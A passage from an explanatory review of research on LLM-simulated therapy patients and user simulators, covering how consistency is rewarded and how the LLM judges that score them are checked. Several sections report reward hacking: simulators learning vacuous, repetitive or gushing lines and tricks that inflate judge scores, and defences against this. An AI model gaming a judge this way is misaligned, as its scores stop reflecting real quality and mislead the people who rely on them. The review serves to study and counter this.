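Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes. When another model rated ten conversations with the trained patient, it gave the patient 40% for adaptability, the lowest score of the three roles. They report no rating from before training, so it is unclear whether training made the patient more rigid.

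The reward also favours saying little of substance, since a speaker who never mentions anything specific can hardly contradict a profile. In another sample, a social work student called Anaís scored a perfect 1.0 by repeating in slightly different words that food brings people together. Repetitive characters also got higher consistency scores in Gong and colleagues' 60-day simulation.

One solution is to keep the profile fixed and separately store what can change. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a simulated patient whose openness depends on the trainee's skill. A model scores each of the trainee's turns for empathy and for questions that invite the patient to say more. The software adds these scores to a running total, which determines whether the patient is guarded, fairly open or very open. The scores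 are weighted to approximate patterns in about 2,000 hours of real therapy.

The prompt contains only the facts the patient would reveal at the current level. While Sam, a stressed teacher, is guarded, her most painful secrets aren't in the prompt, so the model can't reveal them too early. Sam takes about 150 turns to reach the middle level if the trainee shows no skill, but a skilled trainee can get her there in six to eight.

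Twenty clinicians and students talked to two such patients and to versions that had the full profile from the start. The adaptive patients opened up over the session, while the others stayed about the same. For the more expressive character, participants also rated the adaptive version as more consistent, so changing for a reason can make a patient seem more like a single person.

The system is still crude. The total hardly ever falls, so a patient who has opened up won't withdraw after a tactless remark. It also uses a single level for all subjects, the kind of design *PatientAct* (2026) criticises because real clients find some subjects much easier to discuss than others.

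### One judge for training and testing

The Llama judge that scored the lines in training also scored the final test. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them, and this will appear as an improvement in the results.

To check the judge, Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty people rate 75 pieces of dialogue from 1 to 6 and counted ratings of 4 or more as "consistent". According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on average, and people agreed with one another 73% of the time (the text gives 77% and 69%). Individual raters' errors can produce such a gap, so it doesn't make the judge better than a person at recognising consistency in any deep sense. If each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, two raters agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a judge that is always right agrees with each of them in 80%.

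Agreement also varied widely around the average. It was 88% for a patient's consistency with the profile, the measure that mattered most in training, but only 50% for a chat partner's answers to questions.

The judge made a clear error in scoring one of the published student dialogues. The student liked to connect ideas from different subjects and kept linking Greek myths to philosophy and tragedy. The judge explained that all five of the student's lines suited this learning style, but it ended three of the explanations with "YES", which in this prompt meant that the line contradicted the profile. The student therefore scored 0.4 instead of 1. If such errors were common, part of the gain from training could come from learning to write lines that don't trigger them.

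In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to write the next line of everyday conversations, using a judge that rewarded similarity to what the person had really said. Throughout training, the model learned to get higher scores from the judge, but it became worse at predicting the real lines. Human raters preferred the model's lines to the real ones in 36.5% of comparisons before training and in none afterwards, because its lines had become long and gushing. When the researchers trained the model directly on the real lines, without a judge, raters preferred its lines in 47% to 50% of comparisons. The judge had only 3 billion parameters, so its scores were probably easier to inflate than those of the judge that scored Henry.

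Developers can make a judge harder to exploit. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that 20% to 25% of a model's outputs used tricks aimed at the judge. Adding a second model to detect the tricks and a penalty for using them reduced the detected rate to almost zero. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) proposes regularly retraining the judge on the simulator's latest output, because simulators had learned to beat a fixed judge within 75 training steps.

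The final test should still use a different judge, preferably a human one, because two models can miss the same errors. In Contreras's study, models' self-descriptions on one trait, roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, correlated at 0.53 with model judges' scores but only 0.18 with people's scores. Abdulhai and colleagues write that human ratings of the trained models' dialogues confirmed the improvement, but they don't give separate figures. For the patient, Henry, clinicians could talk to the trained and untrained versions without knowing which was which, then judge whether he is still the same person and whether he reveals more in response to a good question than a bad one.
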